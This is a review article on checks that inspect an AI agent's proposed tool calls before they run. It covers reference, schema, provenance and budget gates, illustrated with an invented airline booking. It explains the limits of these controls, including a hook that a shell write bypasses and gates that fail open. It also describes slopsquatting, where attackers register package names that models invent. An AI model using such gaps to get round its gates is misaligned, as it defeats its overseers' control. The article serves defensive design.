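# Checks run before an AI agent acts: references, schemas, conflicting goals and budgets

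## An agent's step and the checks placed before it

A pre-execution check is a program that inspects an AI agent's proposed action and either lets it run or stops it. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly proposes an action and receives the result, until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Agents now edit code, change customers' bookings and spend money, and a wrong step can be hard to reverse.

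The check is possible because a language model only produces text. To act, it must write a tool call, a structured request that specifies a function or command and its arguments. Software outside the model, called the harness, receives the request, runs it and returns the result. Before the harness runs the request, a component called a gate can inspect the proposed action and allow or reject it.

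In an invented example, a traveller holds reservation R7K2, which cost her $480 and includes lounge access. She asks the airline's agent to cancel it and book a cheaper ticket for the same dates, keeping the lounge access and spending no more than $400. The airline limits the run to 40,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write, and that vendors bill by). The agent's four tools are `get_reservation`, `search_flights`, `book_flight` and `cancel_reservation`. For her dates, the airline sells a Basic fare at $290 without lounge access and a Flex fare at $380 with it. The request can therefore succeed, because the Flex fare includes the lounge and is $20 under her limit.

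### One turn of the loop

Anthropic describes the cycle in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. The model receives the request, its standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the conversation so far. It responds with text, one or more tool calls, or both. For the traveller, a sensible first call is `get_reservation` with the argument R7K2. The harness passes the call through any gates the developer has installed, runs it if they allow it, and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and the next turn begins. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call.

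In this kit a gate is a "hook", a function that the developer writes and that runs outside the model. Anthropic explains that the hook receives the tool's name and arguments and can return "allow", "deny", "ask" or "defer". "Ask" sends the call to a person, and "defer" ends the turn so that the application can resume the call later. OpenAI documents the same kind of escalation to a person for its own agents. In its example, an agent calls a tool that cancels a customer's order, and the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the call.

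When a check rejects a call, the tool does not execute, and the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. The run continues, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. The wording of the message affects this next step, so "No reservation R7K7 exists" is more useful than a bare "denied" because it identifies what to correct.

Several gates can inspect the same call, and usually one rejection is enough to stop it. In Anthropic's kit, a denial overrides every other verdict, and even after a hook approves a call, the permission system still applies the developer's list of forbidden tools. A gate covers only the calls that the developer routes to it. In Anthropic's example, a hook protects a file of secrets from the two file-editing tools but doesn't run if the model writes to that file with a shell command.

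When a gate itself breaks, Reddy and two co-authors, who designed gates for an airline agent, let the original call through so that the bug cannot create a false block, the rejection of an action that should have run. When a hook in Anthropic's kit crashes, the call moves on to the ordinary permission rules by default, but the developer can choose to block it instead. A hook that runs out of time blocks the call regardless of that choice. An airline would probably want different settings for `search_flights` and `cancel_reservation`.

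### What a gate computes

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a gate as a function of three things:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

Reddy and colleagues' gates are read-only, so they change nothing in the database, and they call no model. The same call in the same state therefore always gets the same verdict. Escalation adds a third possible output. A model judge, a language model that is given the proposed action and outputs whether it should run, can occupy the same position in the loop. It is a gate in the wider sense of the word, though Reddy and colleagues would not call it one because its output can vary from one call to the next.

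Most of the difficulty is in the third argument, the state. It consists of the facts about the environment when the agent proposes the action, such as which reservations exist, what each fare includes and how much the run has spent. In *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), these facts for a coding agent include the file tree, the working directory, the available packages and the names that each module exports.

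A precondition is a condition that must hold for one particular action to be applicable. Cancelling R7K2 has at least one, that R7K2 exists. Shan and colleagues build a definition on this. Let φ(a) be the set of conditions that an action a takes for granted, and let ψ(p, s) test condition p in state s. The broken assumptions are then

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

and the call is faulty as soon as H contains anything. Their detector, StateMirror, obtains φ(a) by parsing the command or code inside the call, and then runs read-only tests. If the parser cannot determine a value, the detector leaves the condition out, and if a test gives no reliable answer, the condition passes. An empty H therefore means that the detector found nothing wrong, which is a weaker statement than that nothing is wrong.

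An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step of a run, whatever the action, such as "spending on the new ticket stays at or below $400." To protect it, a gate must work out the state s′ that an action would produce and reject the action if the invariant fails in s′. For spending, this takes a single addition. For an action with wide or unclear effects, such as running a script, s′ may be very hard to predict. In *Agents as Software*, an essay that applies ideas from programming languages to agents, Barke and Murali (2026) explain that invariants need tracking because an agent can make several purchases that are each acceptable alone but together exceed the user's budget.

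The state must sometimes also include history. In a worked example from Barke and Murali, an agent calls `issue_refund` for order 4821 with the amount 127. The call has the right form and the order exists, but the gate blocks it because a refund requires that the customer's return has arrived, and the record shows that the item has not even shipped. The agent requests confirmation of the return before trying again.

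### Where the idea comes from

Preconditions and invariants are much older than language models. Relational databases enforce a simple kind with foreign keys. If the customer numbers in a table of orders are defined as references to the customer table, the database rejects an order from a customer who does not exist. Program logic, which Tony Hoare set out in 1969, attaches a precondition P and a postcondition Q to a piece of code, meaning that if P holds beforehand and the code finishes, Q holds afterwards. Shan and colleagues cite this tradition as background to their detector. In automated planning, the STRIPS system of 1971 listed each action's preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes, so that a program could search for a sequence in which every action's preconditions are met when its turn comes. Bertrand Meyer's design by contract applied the same idea to everyday programming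 in the 1980s. The caller of a routine must meet the precondition, the routine must then deliver the postcondition, and the object's invariants must hold before and after.

The most similar system is IMPACT, a platform for software agents from the University of Maryland that predates tool-calling language models by two decades. Its page on *Agent Integrity Constraints* defines a constraint as a condition that the agent's state must always satisfy, which makes it an invariant. Each constraint is an implication, requiring a state that meets one condition to also meet another. One example requires every route the agent creates to be over 90% safe, and another requires everybody to earn less than their boss.

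The main change since then is that the caller is now a language model. In a conventional program, a broken contract usually points to a bug that a programmer can fix once. A language model may later break the same condition in a new way, so the check has to return a written error message to the model during the run.

### A bad action for each family of check

Suppose the agent gets the reservation code wrong and calls `cancel_reservation` with R7K7, which doesn't exist. The call violates referential integrity, the condition that everything an action refers to exists in the current state. One lookup in the reservation table is enough to catch the mistake.

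An agent might call `book_flight` with the departure date "next Friday". Every tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts, and the schema for `book_flight` requires a calendar date. The gate that checks calls before they run can reject this one without looking at the database.

Checks in the other two families need more information than the call contains. Suppose the agent proposes to book the Basic fare because it has the lowest price. The fare exists, the arguments are valid and $290 is under the cap, but Basic excludes lounge access, which is still one of the agent's goals. This is a goal conflict, a set of goals that cannot all be achieved from the current state. If the airline has declared "Basic fare" and "lounge access" mutually exclusive, a gate can detect the conflict by looking up the pair. If the Flex fare rose to $430, no ticket would both include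 lounge access and stay within the price cap, so rejecting individual bookings would not help.

Finally, the run has used 37,000 of its 40,000 tokens when the agent proposes to search all flights for a week on either side. The search would return about 6,000 tokens of results. A budget is a limit on the steps, tokens, time or money a run may use, and here the gate only has to add the 6,000 tokens to the 37,000 already used and compare the total with the limit.

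Barke and Murali describe retail counterparts of all four: malformed arguments, invented identifiers, a workflow that can both return and exchange the same item, and a shopping basket that exceeds the budget. Gates against such errors are structural checks. They test whether an identifier exists, an argument has the right type, two actions are declared mutually exclusive, or enough budget remains, but not whether the action is right.

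Without a gate, the wrong code and the wrong date would cause loud failures, in which the action fails with an error that the agent can read. Shan and colleagues give a typical example from programming, in which the agent's code imports `env` from a module that exports only `Env`, and Python raises an error. The token overrun would also produce an error, but it may come too late for the agent to read. The Basic fare would cause a silent failure, in which the action runs without error but has the wrong effect. The booking would succeed, and the traveller would discover the loss on reaching the lounge.

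Silent failures can also pass every structural check. Suppose the agent calls `cancel_reservation` with the correct code, R7K2, but the airline's policy forbids cancelling this kind of fare. That policy is a domain rule, a business rule that the tool's schema does not express. Reddy and colleagues work with airline tools like this, which confirm that a reservation exists and then cancel it whatever the policy. With a cheap model, 78% of the failures they observed were silent.

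### Three moments for checking a plan

A gate works during a run, but a developer can also check the agent's plan before the run or examine the record afterward. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and sorts them by when verification happens. It defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions (a₁, …, aₙ), each with the state that precedes it.

Checking the whole plan beforehand is the strongest option where it is available. Suppose the agent plans to cancel R7K2 and then book the Flex fare. If the fare sells out in between, the traveller has no ticket. A checker with the full plan can find the bad order before the agent acts. But the plan must be complete, and an agent that picks each action after seeing the last result has no complete plan. Our agent, for example, gets the fares only after it searches. Of the 38 studies, 15 verify beforehand,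 and most of those require a finite workflow that the developer has laid out in advance.

Checking each action before it runs suits the loop much better. It stops the call for R7K7 or the booking of the Basic fare while the database is still intact. It cannot verify actions the model has not yet generated, so it would let the premature cancellation through unless a rule required booking first. Dantas and colleagues find that guarantees of this kind cover only single steps or short horizons. Checking beforehand matters most for steps that cannot be undone, which Barke and Murali say include sending an email and submitting an order.

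Checking the trace, the complete record of a run, after the run ends cannot prevent failures in that run, but it finds problems that no single step revealed. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models' plans in a simulated kitchen, uses both kinds of check. At each step, its simulator tests whether the action and the objects it names exist, then whether the preconditions hold, and records any breach as an immediate failure. After the plan ends, it audits the ingredients for contamination and undercooking, which it records as latent failures. An audit can also protect later runs. Barke and Murali suggest extracting candidate preconditions and invariants from failed traces for people to review.

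Papers use the term "pre-execution" for different checks. Dantas and colleagues reserve it for checks of the whole plan and call the check on each action "runtime verification". But Shan and colleagues, like Reddy and colleagues, call their checks on single actions "pre-execution". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, likewise say that pre-execution checks are for blocking unauthorized actions, and that the trace is for audit and diagnosis.

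### Three views of what to check

Researchers and developers broadly agree that an agent's proposed action should be checked before it is executed, but they disagree about what the check should test. One view, which StateMirror represents well, is that checks of form should come first because they are fast and repeatable and catch indisputable mistakes. A second view, for which Reddy and colleagues' airline gates are the main example, is that the serious damage comes from well-formed calls, so the check must encode the rules of the domain. A third view is that neither form nor written rules can capture what the user asked for, so a model must judge whether the action serves the request. Anthropic's "auto mode" already uses a model to review actions such as shell commands and network requests before they run.

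## Checking form: does what the action names exist?

A reference check looks up everything that a proposed action names and rejects the action if something is missing. One query is enough to check the reservation code R7K7, but a coding agent's actions are harder to check. The command `python reproduce.py` names one file, but that script may import a dozen modules, which must also exist. Shan and colleagues built StateMirror for such agents, and their measurements are the main evidence for checking form first.

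### From a command to a warning

StateMirror first converts the proposed action into a common format that records the type of action, the working directory, the arguments and any shell command or Python code. If the command runs a Python script, StateMirror adds the script's source. It then extracts predicates, the conditions the action depends on. Next, read-only probes test each predicate against the live files, the installed packages and the harness's records. Finally, StateMirror collects the false predicates, which form the set H from the previous section, and writes a warning for each one.

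In one run, for example, the agent was working on a bug in Django, a web framework written in Python. At step 7 it proposed `python reproduce.py`. StateMirror read the script, saw that it imports a module called `repro_app`, and extracted the predicate `importable(repro_app)`. The probe found no such module, so H was not empty. StateMirror stopped the command and returned a warning that named the missing module, and the agent created the missing definitions before continuing. At step 17 the agent tried to run tests from `django/db/models/fields/tests.py`, a file that does not exist. After a second warning, it looked through the test suite, found the project's real test runner and eventually fixed the bug.

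The predicates fall into four families, each with its own probes. In these examples from Shan and colleagues, the condition on the right is false:

| Family | Proposed action | Condition the action assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Python modules and names | a script containing `from dvc import DVC` | the package `dvc` provides `DVC` |
| Files and directories | `python reproduce.py`, run in `/repo` | `/repo/reproduce.py` exists |
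| Commands, tests and runtime | `pytest test_sqlparse.py::test_tokenize -q` | the test file contains `test_tokenize` |
| Harness and tool arguments | `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` | a file named `100` exists |

The last example looks odd because the agent meant lines 100 to 1200, but the tool reads its second argument as a file name.

What must exist depends on the operation. Reading a file requires the file to exist, whereas creating one generally requires only its parent directory. A check that required the file in both cases would stop the agent from creating new files.

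For the same reason, StateMirror blocks an action only when the false predicate is a necessary precondition, such as the existence of the program to run or the file to read. It allows a command that will create the missing file. It also allows an existing test to run when the test's code imports a missing package, because the resulting error helps with diagnosis.

### How often agents name things that do not exist

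Before building the detector, Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, an open-source agent that fixes bugs in code repositories. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9%) assumed something false about the environment. At least one such call occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful runs.

Much of that gap arises because failed runs are longer. They average about 30 calls, compared with about 16 for successful runs. The per-call rates are much closer, at 8.2% and 6.2%.

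Mistakes about files and directories account for 43.3% of the invalid calls, and mistakes about Python modules and names for 41.9%. In another 14.7%, the agent broke the harness's rules for arguments or was wrong about the state of its editor. The agent was wrong about the version of a dependency or runtime in only four calls. A check that does two kinds of lookup can therefore cover most of the invalid calls. But the harness had already rejected 4,880 of the 9,595 calls with its own error message, so SWE-agent had a partial reference check before anyone added StateMirror.

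The other 4,715 calls ran and failed. When the agent recovered, it needed a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens to get the intended command to work. In 30.3% of cases it never retried the command.

These runs are old for this field: they come from a dataset that Nebius, a cloud company, released in 2024. According to Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*, most of the later runs used fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. A model that Nebius trained on this data solved 19.2% of a 50-task sample from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public repositories.

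Shan and colleagues also ran StateMirror live in 2026, on 385 tasks from the same benchmark. It inspected 3,829 actions and issued 50 warnings in 49 tasks, a rate of 1.3%, compared with 7.9% in the older runs. The comparison is rough because the older figure counts invalid calls that annotators confirmed, while the newer one counts warnings from a detector that misses some. But even if StateMirror missed half of the invalid calls, the newer rate would be about a third of the older one. Newer agents seem to name missing things much less often, so any argument for the check has to use the newer rate.

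### What StateMirror catches and what it misses

To measure accuracy, Shan and colleagues collected 2,508 actions from failed runs of four coding agents, choosing actions that had left signs of an error in the record. Annotators judged 1,401 of them invalid. StateMirror flagged 1,075 actions and was right about 1,011 of them, a precision of 0.940. Its recall, the share of invalid actions that it flagged, was 0.722. The median check took 1.50 milliseconds, but one in twenty took more than 0.3 seconds and the slowest took almost 12 seconds. More than half of these actions are invalid, far more than in a normal run, so the precision may not carry over to ordinary use. In the live run, 46 of the 50 flagged actions failed when the harness ran them.

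Most of the 390 misses happened before StateMirror looked anything up. It failed to extract the assumption from the code in 106 cases and from the command in 95, and in 87 more it could not reconstruct a file that the action used. Only 13 misses came from the probes. The hard part is identifying an action's assumptions, which may be in an argument to a library function or in a command's options, where the parser does not find them. Following imports two levels deeper into the repository hardly helped, finding 8 more invalid calls but raising 11 more false alarms.

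Recall was worse on runs that solved their task, at 0.532. More of the errors in those runs involved object attributes or temporary files that are created only while the code runs, so a check that never executes the code cannot detect them.

Shan and colleagues then had three language models judge the same 2,508 actions. The models received a description of the repository and a summary of earlier edits, but not the results of running the actions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

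| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 0.940 | 0.722 | 0.817 | 1.50 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.694 | 0.535 | 0.604 | 17.73 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 0.640 | 0.542 | 0.587 | 14.51 s |
| Kimi K3 | 0.771 | 0.445 | 0.565 | 16.80 s |

The judges also consumed between 1,900 and 19,200 tokens per action, and StateMirror consumed none.

All three judges had a lower F1 than a rule that flagged every action in the set, which would score 0.717 (precision 0.559, recall 1). But the comparison was uneven, because StateMirror could look at the directory, while the judges had to guess from a condensed description whether a file was in it. A judge with permission to list files might do far better, but nobody tested one here. The benchmark also leaves out whether an action serves the user's request, the question for which people mainly propose model judges. The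 result therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a program should check directly whether something exists.

### Blocking the call before it runs

Agents repair most invalid calls once they learn what is missing. Shan and colleagues gave agents 100 such calls together with StateMirror's warnings, and the agents fixed 95. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced a missing name with a similar one that the package did not provide either.

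Shan and colleagues also tested whether blocking faulty calls helps with whole tasks. In 475 further runs of SWE-agent with the model Qwen3.8, StateMirror found a call worth blocking in 79. They replayed each of the 79 runs up to the faulty call, blocked it and let the agent continue. Compared with the original runs, in which the call had gone ahead, average time fell from 739 to 623 seconds (15.8%), tokens from about 805,000 to 710,000 (11.8%) and steps from 56.0 to 52.7. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks in both sets of runs.

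The number of solved tasks stayed at 48 because, without the block, the command fails and Python prints an error that gives much the same information as the warning. The agent usually recovers either way, so the benefit of the check in this trial was a faster recovery. Blocking the invalid call was not enough to fix the 31 tasks that failed in each arm.

Invalid calls were more common in the older runs that failed, but the trial gives no evidence that they caused the failures. More likely, an agent that doesn't understand the repository well both names missing files and writes bad fixes. Still, 79 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several tasks. The savings apply only to affected runs, and averaged over all 475 runs they come to about 16,000 tokens per run.

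### Tool names

The same kind of lookup works wherever a complete list exists. For tools, the list is the harness's own registry. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) describes a check that rejects any call whose tool name is not registered, then compares the arguments with the tool's schema. This check has to run before any permission check, because a permission check reads the risk level attached to a tool, and an invented tool such as `wipe_disk` has none.

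Iyer sent ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. When the models wrote their calls as unconstrained JSON, a common text format for structured data, they invented tools 34 times. When the vendor's interface steered the output towards the listed tools and their schemas, they invented tools only 3 times, all in calls from two small open-weight models. Size made little difference with unconstrained JSON, where a model with 675 billion parameters made invalid calls about as often as models with 7 to 8 billion. Constraining the output therefore prevents most of the invented tool names that a check would otherwise have to catch.

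The danger also depends on the harness. Iyer assumes a harness that executes every call unless a check rejects it, and concedes that one that refuses unknown names already contains a basic version of the check.

The same tool name can exist more than once when an agent combines several collections of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. If two collections both offer a tool called `search`, a gate has to establish which one the call refers to. Iyer counted 154 invalid calls across the ten models in tests of this arrangement.

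A tool can also exist but be unavailable on a particular turn. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) proposes a system in which the model sees a short summary of every tool but the full schemas of only the ten or so that seem relevant to the request. This saves tokens, but the model may call a tool whose arguments it has never seen. A gate therefore rejects any call to a tool outside this set and returns an error that lists the available tools.

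Sadani and Kumar report that the gate acted on 2.3% of turns, and that in 78% of those cases the model picked an available tool on the next turn. These numbers deserve little weight because the evaluation is a simulation. No live agent attempted the tasks, and the success rates are projections from token counts and published data. Sadani and Kumar also claim that the gate never caused an unrecoverable failure, which contradicts their report that three tasks failed because the model did not recover after blocked calls. The gate rejects real tools, so if the ranking leaves out the one tool that the task needs, the rejection is a false block.

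### Packages that do not exist yet

If an agent runs `pip install` with an invented package name, the installation normally fails and does no harm. But anyone can register a new package on PyPI, the public registry for Python, so an attacker can pick a name that models tend to invent and register malware under it. This technique is called slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 coding answers from five recent models and checked every package they mentioned against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model wrote the answer. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of these could target users of all five. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented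 names (1.1%), and at least one of those packages carried malware. The models gave each answer in a single response, and an agent that can search the registry might do better.

Once someone registers an invented package name, the lookup that used to reject it finds it in the registry and lets the installation through. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, therefore add a second layer after the lookup, a classifier that uses ten features of the package's name and registry entry to spot suspicious packages. The classifier's output is a statistical estimate, so it lacks the certainty that makes a lookup attractive.

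A package check can also reject a valid import, because the name in the code may differ from the name in the registry. For example, `import cv2` is correct, but the package to install is `opencv-python`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such imports as inventions, and 26 of the Python names that all five models had supposedly invented turned out to be correct imports. A check with the same flaw would block working code. StateMirror avoids much of this problem by testing whether the module is present in the working environment.

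### Records that exist and are still wrong

A mistyped code may also match someone else's record. If R7K7 is another passenger's reservation, the lookup succeeds, and an airline that checks only whether the reservation exists cancels the wrong person's flight.

A gate can catch this by checking the value's provenance, meaning where it came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure for tracing it. The program first compares the value with what the user wrote and with trusted constants, then with the results of earlier tool calls. If neither matches, it looks for a recognisable transformation of a known value. If the origin is still ambiguous and the argument carries authority, for instance by selecting the record to change, the program treats the value as untrusted. In the remaining cases it consults a language model. R7K7 appears nowhere in the traveller's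 conversation, so such a gate can reject it even though it exists.

*Prefix Executability* (2026) applies a similar rule to whole plans. Every value that a step uses must come from the prompt, the initial state or an earlier step. A plan that books a flight by its number before searching for flights would fail this check.

A gate has to test a value's origin and also whether the value exists in the table that the tool reads. In a case from *From State to Action* (2026), a user picks a museum from a list of search results by its code, osm_id_001. The tool that provides details identifies the museum by a different code, Q123456. If the agent copied the user's code into the call, the value would have a valid origin but would still be the wrong identifier for that tool. To make the correct call, the agent has to find the museum's row in the search results and take the other code from there.

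Both tests can pass when the agent has picked the wrong record. Suppose the traveller writes, "Cancel R7K2, but keep R7M4, my trip in March", and the agent calls `cancel_reservation` with R7M4. The code exists, the reservation is hers, and the value comes from her message. The airline cancels the March trip without an error.

Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, measured mistakes of this sort on 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when the contacts include more than one. They ran five models, each with six methods of choosing and checking calls. No run used the wrong tool, but with the four methods that always act, the agents acted on the wrong record in 24% to 26% of runs. When the right calendar event depended on timing, at least 90% of runs picked the wrong one, while tasks with several versions of a document caused no errors. Because the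 tasks were built to be confusing, the overall rate is a poor guide to ordinary office work.

The remedy that Babu and Indukuri tested is a gate that may ask the user. For each phrase that refers to a record, it scores every candidate between 0 and 1. Let ê be the candidate with the highest score s and e₂ the runner-up. The gate allows the call only if

s(ê) > τ and s(ê) − s(e₂) > δ

where τ is the minimum score and δ the minimum lead. Otherwise the agent asks which record the user means.

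This gate eliminated actions on the wrong record, but completed tasks fell from 74.0% with direct action to 31.7%. Some of its questions were clearly right, because in a few tasks the request did not single out any record, but giving credit for those raises the figure only to 40.0%. Babu and Indukuri report that the gate asked no unnecessary questions, but they count a question as unnecessary only on tasks they had labelled unambiguous. The gate reduced completed tasks by 42 percentage points to avoid 26 points of wrong actions. That is a bad tradeoff for drafting an email, though it may be a good one for cancelling a flight.

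In the experiment, the scores came from a language model that compared the candidates under structured instructions, not from a lookup. A gate meant to stop the cancellation of R7M4 likewise needs something that can read the traveller's message, because the reservation table lists both trips but not which one she wants to keep.

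## Checking form: does the action fit the tool that receives it?

Even when everything a tool call refers to exists, the call is unusable if its arguments don't fit the tool's schema. A schema check compares the arguments with the schema before the harness runs the call.

### What a schema check tests

Many agent tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the permitted structure of JSON data. The airline's schema for `book_flight` might look like this:

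```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "flight":     {"type": "string"},
    "date":       {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
    "fare":       {"enum": ["Basic", "Flex"]},
    "passengers": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 9},
    "max_price":  {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
  },
  "required": ["flight", "date", "fare", "passengers"],
  "additionalProperties": false
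}
```

Here `required` lists the arguments that must be present, `type` sets the kind of value, `enum` lists the allowed values, and `minimum` and `maximum` set the range. The last line forbids arguments the schema does not list. Without it, JSON Schema accepts them, so a call with `max_price` misspelled would pass the check, and the agent could book without a price cap.

The following call fails:

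```json
{"flight": "XY214", "date": "next Friday", "fare": "Economy", "passengers": 0}
```

"Next Friday" is not a calendar date, the airline has no fare called Economy, and zero passengers is below the minimum. This call passes:

```json
{"flight": "XY214", "date": "2026-11-13", "fare": "Basic", "passengers": 1}
```

It would also book the fare without lounge access, because nothing in the schema connects the fare to what the traveller asked for. A date in the past would pass too. Some validators ignore `format` by default, so they would accept "next Friday" as a date.

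*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) separates three kinds of failure. Interface misuse is a call that violates the schema. An execution failure is a valid call that the current state cannot support, such as a request to read a missing file. Semantic misuse is a valid call that does nothing useful for the task. In a pilot, Sigdel and Baral described the same tools to a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) either in prose or as schemas. The schemas reduced interface misuse but not semantic misuse, and no run completed its task with either. Results from such a weak model may not carry over to current agents. But the results are similar on Sigdel and Baral's *ToolMisuseBench* (2026), which has 6,800 tasks. Methods that use the schema recover better from particular faults there, while overall success stays limited.

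### Enforcing the schema while the model writes

A developer can also stop the model from writing an invalid call in the first place. This technique, constrained decoding, works one token at a time. Ordinarily the model assigns a probability pⱼ to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples one. With constrained decoding, a program first tests whether each token would keep the output within the schema. It sets mⱼ to 1 for tokens that pass and 0 for the rest, and the software samples from

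p′ⱼ = mⱼpⱼ / Σₖ mₖpₖ

Once the model has written `"fare": "`, only tokens that can begin "Basic" or "Flex" keep a probability above zero, so "Economy" cannot appear.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. Models wrote code for 395 requests to four web services, including Slack and Google Calendar, with and without constraints derived from each service's specification. The constraints guarantee legal addresses, methods and arguments, so illegal ones fell to zero. When models wrote the whole request, the average share of correct requests rose from 13% to 28%, so most were still wrong. The share reached 57% when the prompt already supplied the address. Many of the models are old, such as Code Llama, and newer ones would probably score higher.

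Their prototype also slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, though Maninger and colleagues note that optimised software can bring the overhead close to zero. A more lasting problem is that a constraint can remove the right answer. As *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) explains, a list of ten permitted tool names excludes the answer "call no tool". In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), constraints raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in choosing tools on one benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1%, because its format errors disappeared. But on a test of reliability, a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because the constraint led it to name a tool when none was suitable. According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a grammar for JSON answers can also have the opposite effect, making tool calls impossible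 in models that mark them with XML-style tags.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives a proof that constraints do no harm if the prompt and the expected output format stay the same. The losses above don't contradict this, because a grammar without a "no tool" option changes which answers the model may give. Adding "none" to the list of tools would restore that option.

Constrained decoding can also hide a failure that the schema check would otherwise catch. Suppose the traveller never gave a date. An unconstrained model might leave out `date`, and the schema check would return an error that prompts the model to ask her for one. A constrained model must write some date, so the call passes the check.

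When the model's vendor enforces the schema during generation, a later check against the same schema will catch few errors. It is still useful for rules that the decoder does not enforce and for calls from models that generate without constraints. Mismatches can also arise outside the call, and these need separate checks. The tool may have changed since the model read its schema, or a value may come from a step whose output has a different form.

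### A tool that changed after the model read its schema

The model writes a call from the schema it has seen, but the tool may change before the harness runs the call, for instance while the call waits for a person's approval. Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 tool collections built for the Model Context Protocol and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

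If a new version of a tool adds a required argument, a check against the current schema rejects the old call. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, studied a worse case, in which the call stays valid but its effect changes. GitHub's tool `create_repository` accepts a call that contains only a name. Version 1.4 then creates a private repository, while version 1.3 creates a public one. A model that has read the schema for 1.4 can correctly leave out the `private` argument. If the operator rolls the tool back to 1.3 before the call runs, the code becomes public. Comparing the schemas would reveal this change, but a tool's behavior can also change while its schema stays the same. One release of the database tool DBHub altered data despite being in read-only mode, and a later release with the same relevant schema refused the same call.

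Kim and Kang propose storing a record of the tool version given to the model. The harness runs the call on that version, or on one successor chosen when the model wrote the call, if an analysis of the successor's code shows that this particular call would have an acceptable effect. They tested the method on six waiting calls, three of which would have created something public under the new version. It blocked those three and ran the others. Requiring the exact old version blocked all six, while approving the new release as a whole let all six run. The test is too small to show how often developers need this method. A much simpler fix for the GitHub tool would be to make `private` a required argument in the schema, so that the model has to include it. A call with `private: true` written out had the same effect in both versions.

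Other changes mislead the model without making its calls invalid. Liu and colleagues had a language model modify 123 tool collections in realistic ways, then ran agents on the results. GPT-5.4's average task-completion score fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10. Across three leading models, planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while schema violations hardly increased. In one case, a new description of a train-ticket tool mentioned that the agent could look up station codes first. The agent did so, then searched only one pair of stations when it should have searched every connection between the two cities. Another language model graded these runs. Scores also differed by 4% to 12% between real older and current versions of tools.

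### When one step's output does not fit the next step

A schema usually describes one tool, but agents pass results from tool to tool. *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies agent workflows in the proof language Lean. In one of its examples, the step `compose_answer` reads the fields `passages` and `summary` from the previous step's output, but that output is JSON without those fields. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the verifier finds the mismatch by comparing what one step produces with what the next one reads.

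Branches make this harder because a step may receive its input by more than one path. The compiler in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) checks that everything a step reads is available and has a compatible type on every path that leads to it. If only one path retrieves a patient's medical record, a later step that needs the record fails the check. The developer must retrieve the record on the other path or rewrite the later step.

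Support for such checks varies between products. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) lists visual type checking for Rivet, a workflow builder, and no verification for its competitor Flowise. AWS's *Predictable task execution*, a guide for developers, recommends explicit schemas for handoffs between agents and warns that workflows break when one side of a handoff changes without the other.

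Like other checks of a whole plan, these need the complete workflow in advance. With the traveller's agent, the harness can only check each result against an output schema and each call against an input schema. The model often fixes a mismatch itself, for example by turning "$400" into 400. But if `search_flights` lists prices in cents, the agent may write her $400 limit as 40000. `book_flight` reads `max_price` in dollars, so the cap becomes $40,000, and the call still passes the schema check because 40000 is a valid integer. A `maximum` of 5,000 in the schema would catch this mistake.

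### Shell commands

Shell commands have no JSON schema. The closest equivalent is a program's help text, which lists the options it accepts. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether software can check commands against this help text, using 9,930 commands for 482 installed tools. The valid commands were 1,986 examples from tldr, a community collection of short command guides. Althoubi altered commands to create 1,986 invalid ones for each of four errors: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option and an invalid short option.

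The verifier has the shell parse the command without running it, looks up the program, and compares each option with a list extracted from the help text and manual. Together these checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The typical check took 2.55 milliseconds once the verifier had stored a tool's options.

The checks for syntax and program names caught every error of those kinds, which together made up half of all errors, and flagged no valid commands. The option check was less reliable. It caught 91.6% of invalid options and caused all 198 false alarms, each because the verifier had failed to extract a real option from the documentation.

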